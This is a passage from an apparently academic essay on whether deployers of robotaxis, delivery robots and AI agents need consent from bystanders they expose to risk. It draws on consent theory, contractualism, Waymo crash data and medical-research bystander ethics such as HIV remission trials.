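The company should expect about ten refusals, and one is enough to stop it. For a 50% chance that everyone agrees, it would need an offer that only one person in 14,400 would refuse. If it asked all million residents, the refusal rate would have to be one in 1.4 million. But if it asked only the twenty people who regularly use one ramp, there would be a 98% chance that all of them would accept the original offer.

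The calculation assumes that each person decides independently, but refusals would probably cluster. A friendly local newspaper might win over nearly everyone, or a bad accident might put off thousands of people at once. This clustering makes unanimous consent more likely than the figure suggests. But a veto also gives people a reason to refuse that has nothing to do with safety, because someone who doesn't mind the cars can hold out for a large payment once everyone else has signed.

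Another problem is that a single refusal would keep the human drivers in the example city, with twenty expected injuries a year instead of ten. Nobody asked the residents about human drivers either. If residents can veto human drivers too, the paralysis problem returns, and the city becomes what *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* calls "a society of stalemates". If they can't, the rule merely favours existing risks over new ones.

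The comparison with surgery fails because a patient who refuses an operation bears most of the consequences herself, while a resident who vetoes the fleet denies its safety benefit to everyone it would have protected. Few people think cities must get each citizen's permission before changing traffic rules, even when the changes affect accident rates on a large scale.

Step 5, which Hansson considers the most important, would matter even if everyone consented. A wheelchair user may want to know why delivery robots can't wait somewhere other than the ramp, but on a consent form she can only accept or reject the robots as they are.

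### Whether people agree by using the street

The company could reply that it doesn't need to ask, because people who keep using the street have agreed to what happens there. Simmons accepts that silence can amount to consent. In his example, a chairman announces that next week's board meeting will be on Tuesday at eight, asks for objections and hears none. The board members have tacitly consented. *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation* sets out five conditions that such cases must meet:

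- People are aware that their consent is being sought.
- They have a reasonable period in which to object, and know how to do it.
- They know when that period ends.
- Objecting is reasonably easy.
- Objecting doesn't have extremely bad consequences for them.

A board whose members could object only by cutting off an arm would fail the last two conditions. A pedestrian's situation on the street fails the first three, because nobody has asked her anything and so no period for objections opens or closes. If she can object only by staying away from streets with robotaxis, it also fails the fourth condition, and if staying away would mean losing her job, it fails the fifth. Many people wouldn't know there was anything to object to, since most passers-by in the street trials mentioned earlier never noticed the robot.

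Someone watching the pedestrian would not think she was agreeing to anything either. Joseph Raz's definition of consent requires that the person believe observers will understand the behaviour as consent. *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent* gives Raz's example of a park with a notice saying that everyone who enters must follow certain rules. People typically enter to enjoy the park, without meaning to take on an obligation.

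Puryear (2019), in *Consent by Residence*, argues that the usual standards for consent are too strict. At a port terminal in Barbados, he walked past a sign saying that anyone who entered was deemed to consent to a search. He only wanted to get into town, but he argues that he consented, whether or not he intended to, because he had read the sign and entered freely. He also argues that people can consent without knowing it, as long as they could reasonably be expected to know, and that staying somewhere can be voluntary even for someone who couldn't have left.

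If a city put up signs saying that anyone who enters accepts the risk from robotaxis, pedestrians would know about the risk, but walking past the signs wouldn't amount to consent. Puryear seems right that a person can consent without having consent as a goal. But the port authorities control the terminal and can set conditions for entering it, whereas a robotaxi company doesn't own the pavement, and the pedestrian was entitled to walk there before the company arrived. If the company could acquire her consent by announcing that her next step would count as consent, anyone else with a sign could do the same. A city has a better claim to set rules for its streets, but that claim comes from its political authority, and the sign would add little to it.

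It is also doubtful that someone who can't avoid a street consents by using it. Puryear's argument may work for a person who would happily have walked there anyway, but it is much less convincing for someone who has written to the council to object and still has to use the street to get to work.

Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, drops residence and defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent. This is an improvement, because the letter writer would then count as dissenting. But Cíbik is defending a theory of political legitimacy, and if his definition were applied to companies, people would count as consenting to products they hadn't noticed. O'Neill warns that tacit consent can be stretched to cover everything a person doesn't actively oppose, when she may be silent only because she doesn't understand what is going on or is afraid of what will happen if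 she objects.

The internet gives people more chances to signal agreement. Someone who posts a professional profile presumably wants recruiters to read it, and might well agree to an automated search if asked. Simmons distinguishes showing that one would agree from actually consenting. O'Neill's point also applies, since permission to read a profile doesn't extend to letting an agent remove its owner from a list of candidates. A person contacted by an agent comes closer to giving tacit consent if the first message says plainly that an AI agent is writing and for whom. Replying is then rather like a patient holding out her arm for a needle. The person has agreed to a conversation, though probably not to the agent storing what they say for some other purpose.

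### Adapting consent instead of dropping it

Some writers think consent can work outside medicine if it is used selectively. In *Informed Consent in Asymmetrical Relationships*, Spruit, van de Poel and Doorn (2016) consider engineered nanomaterials, tiny particles that companies began putting into products such as sports equipment and shoe polish before their health effects were well understood. They accept that consent doesn't suit collective exposure, and focus instead on consumers who buy such products and workers who handle them. They also reject the objection that nobody can give informed consent to unknown risks, because volunteers in drug trials do so when researchers are honest about what they don't know. A robotaxi company could be equally open about the limits of its test data.

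In their view, valid consent depends on how much room a relationship leaves for reflection, and three features of the relationship matter most:

- Dependency is a problem when one side controls the information or has power over the other.
- Personal proximity makes it easier to explain a risk and check that the other person has understood, but it can also make refusal awkward.
- Shared interests give the person imposing the risk a reason to look after the person bearing it.

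Individual consent is hard to obtain from a pedestrian because she depends on the robotaxi company for risk figures, will probably never speak to anyone who works there, and the company's interest in her safety competes with its interest in keeping rides cheap.

Individual consent is easier to obtain in small groups. If an agent's owner asks the seven other members of a group chat, and each is 95% likely to agree, all of them will agree about 70% of the time. A refusal only keeps the agent out of that chat, so letting each member veto it is no more troublesome than letting a patient refuse treatment. The same applies when an employee wants to connect an agent to a team's shared workspace. However, Spruit and colleagues note that people may go along with a decision in order to preserve a relationship, and a junior colleague might find it hard to say no to a manager's agent.

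*Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice* (Asveld, 2006) compares medical consent with the harder case of consent to technologies that affect the public at large. Patients who see a doctor have usually accepted the aims of medicine, but people often dispute the aims of a new technology. Dutch opponents of 3G phone masts, for example, complained that the old masts were good enough for messages and that the new ones would only serve people addicted to games. Technology experts also rely on more debatable assumptions to estimate risks, because they can't control how people will use a product once it is on sale. Asveld concludes that a consent procedure for technology should include wider debate about its aims as well as its risks, but that no individual's judgment should be binding.

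This answers Hansson's complaint about finished proposals, since residents could ask whether the city needs robotaxis at all. But it does so by removing the power to refuse, which makes it closer to consultation than to consent. Consultation may well be the right thing to offer a million people, but calling it consent would let a company claim the permission of people who argued against its plans and lost.

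Each person's power could also depend on what she has at stake, with a veto only for those a project affects most seriously. Wheelchair users might then have a veto over delivery robots, while other residents had only a say. But this brings back the 10,000 vetoes and the one chance in 22,000 that nobody refuses. Giving the twenty regular users of a ramp a veto over robots at that ramp is far more practical, because the company can respect a refusal without withdrawing from the whole city.

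### What opt-outs preserve

Under an opt-out, the deployer proceeds without permission but stops for any individual who objects. Some hospitals, for example, test every incoming patient for HIV unless the patient declines. Defenders of such policies call this presumed consent and say that it respects the patient's authority as long as opting out is easy. Critics reply that a patient who has never heard of the policy hasn't consented to anything, and on this they are surely right.

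An opt-out can let bystanders refuse even if it doesn't give the deployer their permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that informed consent may be a bundle of requirements, some stricter than others. A busy nurse needn't explain the remote risks of a blood test to each patient, but she may not hold down a patient who refuses. By analogy, a deployer that needn't ask every bystander for consent might still have to respect a clear refusal when it reasonably can.

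A stranger who receives messages from an agent can easily block it without affecting anyone but its owner. But the first message has already taken up his time, and the block doesn't stop other agents. If 200 deployers each send him one message and each block takes two minutes, he will spend more than six hours blocking them. A single register that every deployer had to check would spare him this.

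If residents could opt out of exposure to self-driving cars through no-go zones around their homes, even a few opt-outs could close much of a city to the cars. Suppose one resident in a thousand opts out in a city of one million people and 200 square kilometres, and the company keeps its cars at least 200 metres from each of those 1,000 homes. If the homes were scattered at random, the zones would cover nearly half the city. Blind people living inside the zones would lose their rides, and the people who opted out would still encounter the cars whenever they left the zones. A zone around a hospital entrance or a ramp makes more sense because it protects everyone who needs that spot, but it would be a traffic rule rather than an individual choice.

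The company could instead give objectors a beacon that signals its cars to keep well away. The beacon would work wherever the person went, but it would also let the company track her, and she would have to carry it to get distance she may have been owed anyway.

An opt-out is least useful to the woman ranked by a recruiter's agent. If most recruiters search with agents, removing herself from the rankings could mean that nobody calls her again, so the opt-out would fail Simmons's condition about the consequences of dissent. A right to have a person review her profile might serve her better, because she could refuse the agent without giving up her chance at the job.

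These arrangements help only people who know about the agent and object to it. A city that lets robotaxis drive past everyone else needs a justification other than their consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a similar point about taking organs from dead people who never registered an objection. Such a policy may be defensible, but mainly because the recipients gain so much and the dead lose so little, whereas pedestrians have much more to lose.

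## Justifying risk without asking

The obvious justification is safety. If robotaxis injure fewer people than human drivers do, everyone who walks along a street has a reason to want them. Everyone would therefore agree to them if asked, so a company might regard asking a million people as a formality.

This argument works only if the cars are safer and a lower total is good for each person who faces the risk. Even then, it isn't obvious why agreement that nobody gave should count for anything.

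### Whether the cars are safer

The largest body of evidence comes from a company with an interest in the answer. In September 2026, Waymo published an analysis of the 271.3 million miles that its cars had driven without a human driver up to the end of June, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The cars had 82% fewer crashes in which anybody was hurt than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 841 fewer crashes. People outside cars did at least as well as the average:

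| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% fewer |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |

Waymo's researchers used police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where the company operates to work out what human drivers would have done. They included only passenger vehicles on surface streets, so the figures for both Waymo and human drivers exclude freeways. They gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where robotaxis drive most, because busy areas tend to have more crashes per mile. The comparison counts crashes regardless of who caused them, and injuries to anyone involved, inside or outside the Waymo.

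The researchers also raised the figure for human drivers, because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. A sceptic is most likely to question this adjustment, since it is a national estimate and, as Waymo admits, reporting may differ from place to place. But dropping it would only shrink the difference from 82% to about 74%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, analyzed about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It reported in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which is very close to Waymo's own figure, and 68% fewer crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them to the police. The reduction in this second group ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, except in Austin, where Waymo's rate was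 4% higher than human drivers', though the sample there was small.

IIHS couldn't calculate rates for other robotaxi companies because they don't publish how far their cars drive. The safety argument therefore applies only to Waymo's fleet, and another company can't rely on it just because its cars also have no driver. Waymo also doesn't give a separate figure for deaths, because its cars haven't yet driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

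Seven pedestrian crashes is a small number, but it would have to be far below the true average to overturn the result. Even if the true average were 14, near the top of the usual 95% range, the reduction would be about 85%. The figures provide much weaker evidence about particular kinds of pedestrian. Suppose one pedestrian in a hundred uses a wheelchair, and human drivers hit wheelchair users as often as they hit anyone else. The benchmark would then predict about one crash injuring a wheelchair user. If Waymo's cars were twice as dangerous to wheelchair users as human drivers are, there would still be a 16% chance of seeing no such crash in 271 million miles.

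The comparison is also per mile, but injuries per year matter more to a city. Some of Waymo's miles don't replace human driving, because some riders would otherwise have walked or taken a bus, and the cars also drive empty between rides. Since Waymo's injury rate is about 18% of the human rate, its fleet lowers the total as long as more than 18% of its miles replace human-driven miles, which seems likely. For pedestrians as a whole, then, Waymo's cars are very probably safer than the drivers they replace.

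### When imagined agreement counts

Suppose the woman with the headphones would have agreed to the cars if asked. Nobody asked her, so she has not consented. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) compares relying on consent that someone would have given to telling a thirsty person that there would have been water in other circumstances. The imagined consent may also add nothing to the justification. If she would agree because the cars make her safer, her safety seems to justify the cars directly.

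Yet hypothetical consent does seem to matter in some cases. A doctor may give blood to an unconscious patient who would have wanted it. Enoch considers two unconscious patients who would both have refused, a Christian Scientist whose religion forbids transfusions and a man who is terrified of needles. Giving blood to the man seems fine, but giving it to the Christian Scientist seems much more troubling. Enoch explains the difference by saying that the Christian Scientist's faith is part of who she takes herself to be, while the man may regard his fear as a nuisance he would happily lose.

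On this account, actual consent can protect non-alienation, which means that people's lives go according to commitments they recognise as their own, and sovereignty, which means having the final say. Enoch illustrates sovereignty with a father who asks for the salt and a daughter who won't pass it because she is worried about his health. None of his deep commitments are at stake, but the decision is still his. Hypothetical consent can serve non-alienation, because treating someone as she would have wanted can respect what she cares about, but it can't serve sovereignty, which requires her to make the decision herself.

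This also answers the worry that imagined consent adds nothing to the justification. The doctor withholds the blood because the patient is committed to Christian Science, whether or not it is true, and a patient with some other faith that forbids transfusions would have the same claim. This is slightly awkward for a robotaxi company, which can't justify the risk just by pointing to what a sensible person would want. Most residents surely care about not being run over. But someone deeply committed to the view that machines shouldn't make decisions about human lives resembles the Christian Scientist, and a good safety record won't change what she would have said.

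Sovereignty is harder to apply to a street, because no single pedestrian can have a veto over who drives there. But the residents together may well have the final say. Enoch argues that a dictatorship that governs in line with everyone's deep commitments is still a dictatorship, and calls accounts of political authority that rest on hypothetical consent "hopeless". So "you would have agreed" might satisfy a resident who complains that the cars go against everything she values, but it doesn't answer one who complains that the company made the decision instead of the city.

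The appeal is also weaker when asking would have been easy. The unconscious patient can't answer, but the recruiter could have written to the woman the agent ranked. Enoch mentions the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend you a book but would resent your taking it without asking. The ranked woman might feel the same way about the use of her profile, even if she would have said yes.

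### Justifying a risk to each person

In T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it could reasonably be rejected. The reasons that count are those that anyone in a given position would normally have, so the theory doesn't depend on guessing what particular people would say.

*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) sets out two rules for this test. Only the reasons of single individuals count, so people can't add their complaints together. And a person can't reasonably reject a principle because it burdens them if every alternative would burden someone else much more. Suppose killing Bob would spare ten million people slight discomfort. Bob's complaint is far stronger than that of any one of those people, and their number makes no difference.

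Risk makes this harder, because nobody knows in advance who will be in Bob's position. Endörfer discusses an example in which parts occasionally fall off aeroplanes. Ten million people live under the flight paths and never fly. Each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of severe injury, so about ten will be severely injured. One is Jeb, an Amish farmer, who loses an arm while tilling his field.

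Ex ante contractualists judge the policy by each person's prospects beforehand. Before the accident, Jeb could complain only of a one-in-a-million risk, which is less than what travellers would lose if nobody could fly, so they conclude that flying is permissible. Endörfer attributes this view to Aaron James and to Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*. Ex post contractualists such as Sophia Reibetanz reply that we already know somebody will lose an arm, and that this person's complaint should count in full even though we don't yet know who it will be. They conclude that flying is wrong, because losing an arm is worse than being unable to fly.

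Ex post contractualism seems to forbid almost any useful activity that will eventually hurt someone, including running city buses as well as robotaxis. This is close to the paralysis problem. Endörfer thinks the view can avoid it if the injured receive enough compensation.

Ex ante contractualism faces a difficulty because it treats identified and statistical victims so differently. Suppose a city has to choose between two software updates. The first will certainly injure Ann, because the cars can't detect her front gate. The second will injure five of the city's million residents, and nobody can tell which five. Ann's injury is certain under the first update, while each resident's risk under the second is only five in a million, so the ex ante view favours the second. Its defenders can say that Ann would be right to feel singled out, but the five will be hurt just as badly, and they too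 will be identifiable once they are injured.

In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen objects that the ex ante view gives weight to facts about identity that shouldn't matter, while the ex post view misjudges ordinary social risks, and proposes a way of combining the two. One could also object that the ex ante view rewards ignorance. If an analyst in the example city breaks down the average risk and discovers that wheelchair users face a higher one, the wheelchair users' complaint becomes twenty times stronger, although the cars are driving exactly as before. A better version would count the risks that the company ought to have found, which would at least remove its incentive not to look.

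Endörfer's own objection concerns the choice between paying everyone a little for the risk and paying only the injured. For the people under the flight paths, 50 cents each and $500,000 per victim are equally good prospects, so the ex ante view gives them no reason to reject the 50 cents, even though leaving Jeb with only that after his accident would be callous. A defender could say that everyone has a duty to help Jeb anyway. But if that help is worth as much as the $500,000, ex post contractualists can permit flying too, and the ex ante view loses its main advantage. If the help only gets Jeb to a hospital, leaving him with 50 cents is still callous.

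### A town of riders and walkers

In the flight-path example, one group gets the benefits and a separate group only bears the risk. Frick calls such cases "competitive at the ex ante stage". A robotaxi policy could have a similar structure even if it makes a town much safer.

Imagine a town with 900,000 riders, who go everywhere by car, and 100,000 walkers, who never do. A new driving policy would make the cars very good at avoiding each other, partly by having them drive closer to the pavement.

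| | Present policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly injury risk to each rider | 2 in 100,000 | 0.5 in 100,000 |
| Expected injuries among riders | 18 | 4.5 |
| Yearly injury risk to each walker | 2 in 100,000 | 4 in 100,000 |
| Expected injuries among walkers | 2 | 4 |
| Expected injuries in the town | 20 | 8.5 |

The new policy passes a test based only on total harm, because it prevents 11.5 injuries a year. A person-by-person comparison is based on the strongest individual complaint. Under the present policy, each rider misses out on a risk reduction of 1.5 in 100,000. Under the new one, each walker faces an extra risk of 2 in 100,000. The walker's complaint is stronger, and the riders can't combine theirs to outweigh it, so the new policy fails this comparison.

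The claim that everyone would agree is wrong because the walkers know that they are walkers. Someone who didn't know which group she was in should certainly agree, since she would have a nine-in-ten chance of being a rider and her expected risk would fall from 2 to 0.85 in 100,000. If people moved between the two groups, anyone who spent less than about 43% of her life as a walker would still face less risk overall. A student who will buy a car in a few years may be in that position, but somebody who can't afford the rides, or whose wheelchair doesn't fit in the cars, won't be.

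This argument for the walkers seems weaker when there are fewer of them. Suppose there are only 1,000 walkers and 999,000 riders, with individual risks unchanged. The new policy would cut expected injuries from 20 to about 5 a year, but the person-by-person comparison would still reject it. The town would accept about fifteen more injuries every year to spare the walkers one extra injury every fifty years. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, doubts that contractualists can deal with risk at all without trading some people's interests against others', and with only 1,000 walkers it is hard to disagree.

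The person-by-person comparison also protects the walkers less than it seems to. If the new policy raised their risk to 3.4 instead of 4, each of them would lose 1.4, slightly less than each rider gains, and the policy would pass. *Nonconsequentialist Precaution* (Morgan-Knapp 2015) defends a stricter rule, under which regulators should permit a beneficial but risky activity only if nobody can expect to end up worse off. This would protect the walkers from any expected loss, but would also let a very small group block a very large benefit.

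Often the best response is to look for a third policy. Suppose the cars could leave more room beside the pavement, which would bring the walkers' risk back down to 2 in 100,000 and raise the riders' risk from 0.5 to 0.7. The expected total would be 8.3 injuries, slightly better than before, and nobody would be worse off than under the present policy. Morgan-Knapp's rule gives a reason to look for such a policy, since strict safety standards are one way to make sure that nobody loses. A company that reports only the total has no particular reason to look for one.

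Pedestrians have gained more than most in Waymo's actual figures, unlike in the invented town. So the walkers' complaint isn't a good objection to Waymo's fleet on behalf of pedestrians in general. It could still apply to a smaller group that the averages hide, or to another company's cars.

### How people share out risk in traffic

Philosophers disagree about whether the number of people harmed should count, so it helps to know what other people think. In most experiments on driverless cars, participants have decided whom a car should kill when a crash is unavoidable. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) reports four experiments in which participants were asked to program a car to save either its driver or five pedestrians. Most chose to save the pedestrians, though the perceived risk of injury affected their choices.

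In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) studied ordinary driving. Each participant saw a picture of a driverless car between two other road users and could move the car left or right in 99 steps. Moving it closer to one road user made a collision with that road user more likely, and any collision would kill everyone involved. The overall chance of a crash was very small, and was lowest when the car drove in the middle.

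Krügel and Uhl used 29 versions of the picture. They varied the number of people in the neighbouring cars, sometimes put a cyclist on the right, and asked some participants to imagine riding in the yellow car. They recruited a representative sample in Germany but kept only the 1,807 of 4,104 people who answered both control questions correctly, so the final group may be less typical of the country.

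With one person in each neighbouring car, participants put the yellow car almost exactly in the middle. When one car held more people, they moved the yellow car towards the emptier one, by about two steps for each extra passenger. They seem to have understood that this made a crash more likely. In a follow-up, Krügel and Uhl asked 51 participants where a crash was least likely, and their average answer was the middle. Participants who imagined being in the yellow car behaved much like the others, so they were willing to accept a slightly higher chance of dying to make a worse crash less likely.

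Participants gave cyclists slightly more room than a car with one occupant, but the difference was statistically clear only when the car on the other side held four or five people. Participants still moved closer to the cyclist as the number of people in the other car increased.

These participants considered how many people were at risk, which is closer to the total-harm test than to the person-by-person comparison. But none of them had to imagine being the cyclist, or sitting alone in the emptier car. The experiment shows that people will accept some extra risk as passengers and impose some on a stranger, but not that the stranger would accept it.

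Krügel and Uhl suggest that software trained on the judgments of a representative sample could be seen as a way to build "aggregate consensus". This would be better than leaving the decision to a handful of engineers, but "consensus" is too strong a word. Half the participants might have chosen a position further from the cyclist than the average, and even a cyclist who strongly objects to the average position is counted as part of the consensus.

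### What a lower total leaves out

Even if nobody objected to adding up injuries, what the total shows would depend on what it is compared with. Streetsblog's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) objects in its title to the comparison with human drivers. The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so being safer than that average isn't obviously good enough for a machine that is never any of these.

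Waymo uses a stricter standard in some of its own research, comparing its cars with an unimpaired driver who is looking at the danger. It can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. Waymo also cites a comparison of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 90% fewer than the newest ones, so the age of human-driven cars explains little of the difference.

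The more important comparison is with what the company could have done instead. Endörfer quotes Yunmeng Cai's principle that people can reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit was available with less risk. Suppose the example city's fleet cuts serious injuries from twenty to ten a year, but a better sensor that adds a few cents to each ride would cut them to six. The four people hurt for lack of the sensor can fairly complain, and telling them that the fleet prevented ten other injuries doesn't answer their complaint.

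A total also gives poor guidance about which problem to fix first. Of the ten expected injuries in the example city, two are among its 10,000 wheelchair users and eight among its other 990,000 residents. Suppose the company's engineers have time for only one of two updates before winter:

- A general update would prevent three injuries a year among the other residents, lowering each person's risk by about 0.3 in 100,000.
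- A wheelchair update would prevent 1.9 injuries a year, lowering each wheelchair user's risk by 19 in 100,000, to the city's average.

The general update prevents more injuries, but the wheelchair update does over sixty times as much for each person it helps. In *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, John (2014) discusses the same conflict in public health, where saving the most people can mean neglecting those most at risk. John finds that ex ante contractualism matches our intuitions in many such cases but probably can't match all of them, and so can't be a complete ethics of risk. That seems right. Here the wheelchair users should probably come first, because helping them first would add few injuries in total and their risk is much higher than everyone else's. If the general update prevented three hundred injuries instead of three, it would be very hard to tell the people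 it protects to wait.

### The cost of waiting

Defenders of the cars can reply that this caution also leads to injuries. In March 2026, when its fleet was driving over four million miles a week, Waymo estimated that it was preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. If that is right, keeping a fleet of that size off the roads for a year would mean about 46 more such crashes. The people hurt would be statistical victims, because nobody would know which of them had been injured as a result of the delay.

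Waymo also cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, that compared releasing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones. Earlier release prevented more harm in the study's model. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins of the Governors Highway Safety Association complains that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

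The invented town shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose the company needs six months to develop the third policy, which leaves more room for walkers. Waiting for it would mean an expected 6.75 more injuries among riders and one fewer among walkers than adopting the new policy at once. The third policy's total is only 0.2 injuries a year lower than the new policy's, so it would take almost 29 years to make up for the delay. Anyone who cares only about the total should adopt the new policy immediately, and might never develop the third.

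But the town has options between waiting and allowing the policy unconditionally. It could allow the new policy now on roads that have no walkers, and elsewhere once the cars leave enough room. Or it could allow it everywhere for six months, on the condition that the company pays for any walker's injuries and withdraws the policy if the fix isn't ready by then. The walkers would still face a higher risk for those six months, but they would know when it would end. Without a deadline, the company could keep saying that more people die every month its cars are in the workshop.

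The argument that waiting would lose lives also depends on knowing that the cars are safer, and the best evidence comes from letting them drive. Nobody had 271 million miles of results when Waymo first sent out cars without drivers, and a new competitor has no such record now. IIHS warns that the current reporting system isn't good enough for continuous monitoring if fleets expand greatly. A company that justifies deployment by the lives its cars will save could at least publish how far they drive and whom they injure.

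Deployers of software agents usually can't publish a record showing that their agents do less harm than people. A recruiter's agent might treat candidates more fairly on average than a tired recruiter does, and a candidate it ranked too low might have done even worse with a human. But there is no official record of candidates who never got a call, so the recruiter can't yet show that the agent reduces total harm.

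## What medical research owes to people outside the trial

Companies learn how safe their agents are partly by running them among people who never agreed to help. Medical researchers have a similar problem when a trial endangers people who aren't in it. Ethicists call these people research bystanders and disagree about whether researchers must ask for their consent, tell them about the risk, or only keep the risk low.

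### The partner who never signed a form

People with HIV who take antiretroviral drugs are very unlikely to infect a sexual partner. But researchers looking for a cure often ask volunteers to stop taking the drugs, because no reliable test can measure how much virus remains hidden in the body. The volunteer hears about the risks and signs a consent form, but his partner, who could now catch HIV, may not know about the trial.

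Eyal and Deeks (2019) explain in *Risk to Nonparticipants in HIV Remission Studies With Treatment Interruption* why some pauses in treatment are much more dangerous than others. Researchers who only want to know whether the virus has gone can test the volunteer every week and restart the drugs as soon as it reappears, but to find out whether his immune system can control the virus, they have to let it multiply first. In a study of 40 macaques with the monkey equivalent of HIV, the virus returned two to three weeks after treatment stopped. Levels stayed high for several more weeks before the animals that had received two experimental therapies brought the virus under control. Restarting treatment at the first sign of the virus would have hidden this success. A similar trial in humans could leave volunteers infectious for weeks.

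Partners of trial volunteers have caught HIV after the volunteers stopped treatment. aidsmap, an HIV news service, describes a Spanish vaccine trial in 2016 in which a volunteer's virus rebounded four weeks after he stopped treatment. Four weeks later, he and his male partner both reported symptoms of acute infection, and their viruses matched genetically.

US research rules protect the volunteer but not the volunteer's partner. The main set of rules, the Common Rule, defines a human subject as a living person whom researchers study through interaction or intervention, or whose identifiable private information they use. The partner usually fits neither description. *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021), the report of a workshop at the US Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), notes that no regulation requires anybody to protect third parties. According to Steel's *Why Engage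 Communities in Biomedical Research?* (2026), there is also no specific limit on the risk that researchers may impose on them.

Eyal and Deeks report that volunteers' partners normally receive no warning or advice, and that researchers don't always offer them preventive drugs (PrEP). Unlike the volunteer, who might be cured, the partner can't benefit directly. Yet researchers regularly exclude pregnant women from these trials to protect another bystander, the fetus.

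*Ethical considerations for HIV remission clinical research* (2021) warns that seeking out volunteers' partners to ask for their consent could cause conflict between a couple or expose a relationship that somebody wants to keep secret. Some volunteers have several partners, or don't know their partners' names. Rules that force researchers to inform partners also tend to discourage people from joining. The article concludes that getting partners' consent is probably too difficult, but that researchers can at least tell volunteers about the danger.

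*How to Address the Risk of HIV Transmission in Remission Studies* (Eyal 2019) recommends a "low-hanging fruit" approach while ethicists disagree about what volunteers' sexual partners are owed. Counselling volunteers about safer sex and offering PrEP to steady partners seem like obvious measures to take, yet Eyal and Deeks found that few trials took them. One obstacle is the belief, which they say is false, that a sponsor who protects partners becomes liable if those partners are infected.

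### Whether the trial uses the partner

Perhaps it isn't an oversight that the volunteer has a veto and the partner doesn't. Walen (2020), in *Using, risking, and consent*, defends the difference with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers use participants as a means of conducting the trial and achieving the good that is supposed to justify the risk.
2. It is normally wrong to use people in a way that puts them at substantial risk unless they consent.
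3. So researchers normally need participants' consent before exposing them to substantial risk.
4. Bystanders may face a similar risk, but researchers don't use them as a means.
5. So researchers can more often expose bystanders to such a risk without their consent.

One way to test step 4 is to imagine the trial without the bystander. If the volunteer were single, researchers would learn just as much from him and the trial would be easier to run, whereas without volunteers there would be no trial. Many people draw the same distinction, often called the means principle, in the example of a runaway tram. They think it is permissible to divert the tram from five people towards one, but not to stop it by pushing a man in front of it, which, unlike diverting it, works only if somebody is hit.

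The partner might answer that HIV is just as bad for him whether or not anyone used him. Steel cites the bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch, who finds it hard to reconcile the two groups' different protections with their apparent moral equality. Walen could accept that the partner's health matters equally, because the means principle only restricts how people may be made to serve others' ends. But this explains at most why the partner has no veto, not why he should go without a warning or an offer of PrEP, since neither would let him stop the trial.

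Steel adds to the earlier case against individual vetoes by arguing that two people's vetoes can conflict. If a pedestrian could forbid you to drive, and your downstairs neighbour could forbid you to stay at home because your floor might collapse, you would have no permissible option.

Step 4 also fails in some trials. Trials of PrEP itself often require participants to have a sexual partner, because a drug can't prevent infections among people who are never exposed to the virus. Researchers therefore need these partners to get a result, even if they never meet them. This doesn't show that the trial makes the partners less safe, and Walen's argument supports requiring consent mainly when a study both relies on people and endangers them.

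### How much risk a bystander may face

If researchers don't need the partner's consent, something else has to limit the risk they impose on him. The philosopher Helen Frowe argues that the limit should depend on what the trial could achieve. Like Walen, she thinks participants' consent matters so much because researchers use them. Harm to a bystander is a side effect, which is easier to justify, especially when the expected benefit is large. On this view, a trial that might prevent 100,000 infections may expose partners to more risk than one that might prevent 100.

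Others have proposed a fixed, low limit. In 2017, a panel that included the bioethicists Seema Shah and Jonathan Kimmelman reported to NIAID, the US institute for research on infectious diseases, on whether researchers could deliberately infect volunteers with Zika to test vaccines. The volunteers would probably have had a mild illness or none. But they could have passed the virus to others through sex or mosquito bites, and in one US registry 11% of women infected in the first three months of pregnancy had babies with birth defects. The panel concluded that risks to third parties were reasonable only if researchers could reduce them to near zero.

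It gave several reasons. Third parties usually haven't consented and may not know they are at risk, and children among them can't protect their own interests. People also react especially badly to risks they didn't choose, and vaccine researchers will later need large numbers of healthy people to trust them. Trials that infect volunteers with malaria or dengue can meet the standard by isolating everyone until they test negative. For Zika, nobody knew how long isolation would have to last. The virus had turned up in semen 93 days after infection, while most such trials confine people for no more than ten days.

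The panel also suggested enrolling only women. A man in the trial might infect a partner who didn't know she was at risk, whereas a female volunteer could be screened, counselled and asked to consent to the risk of an affected pregnancy. This is a clever way to protect bystanders because it moves much of the risk to someone who can refuse it.

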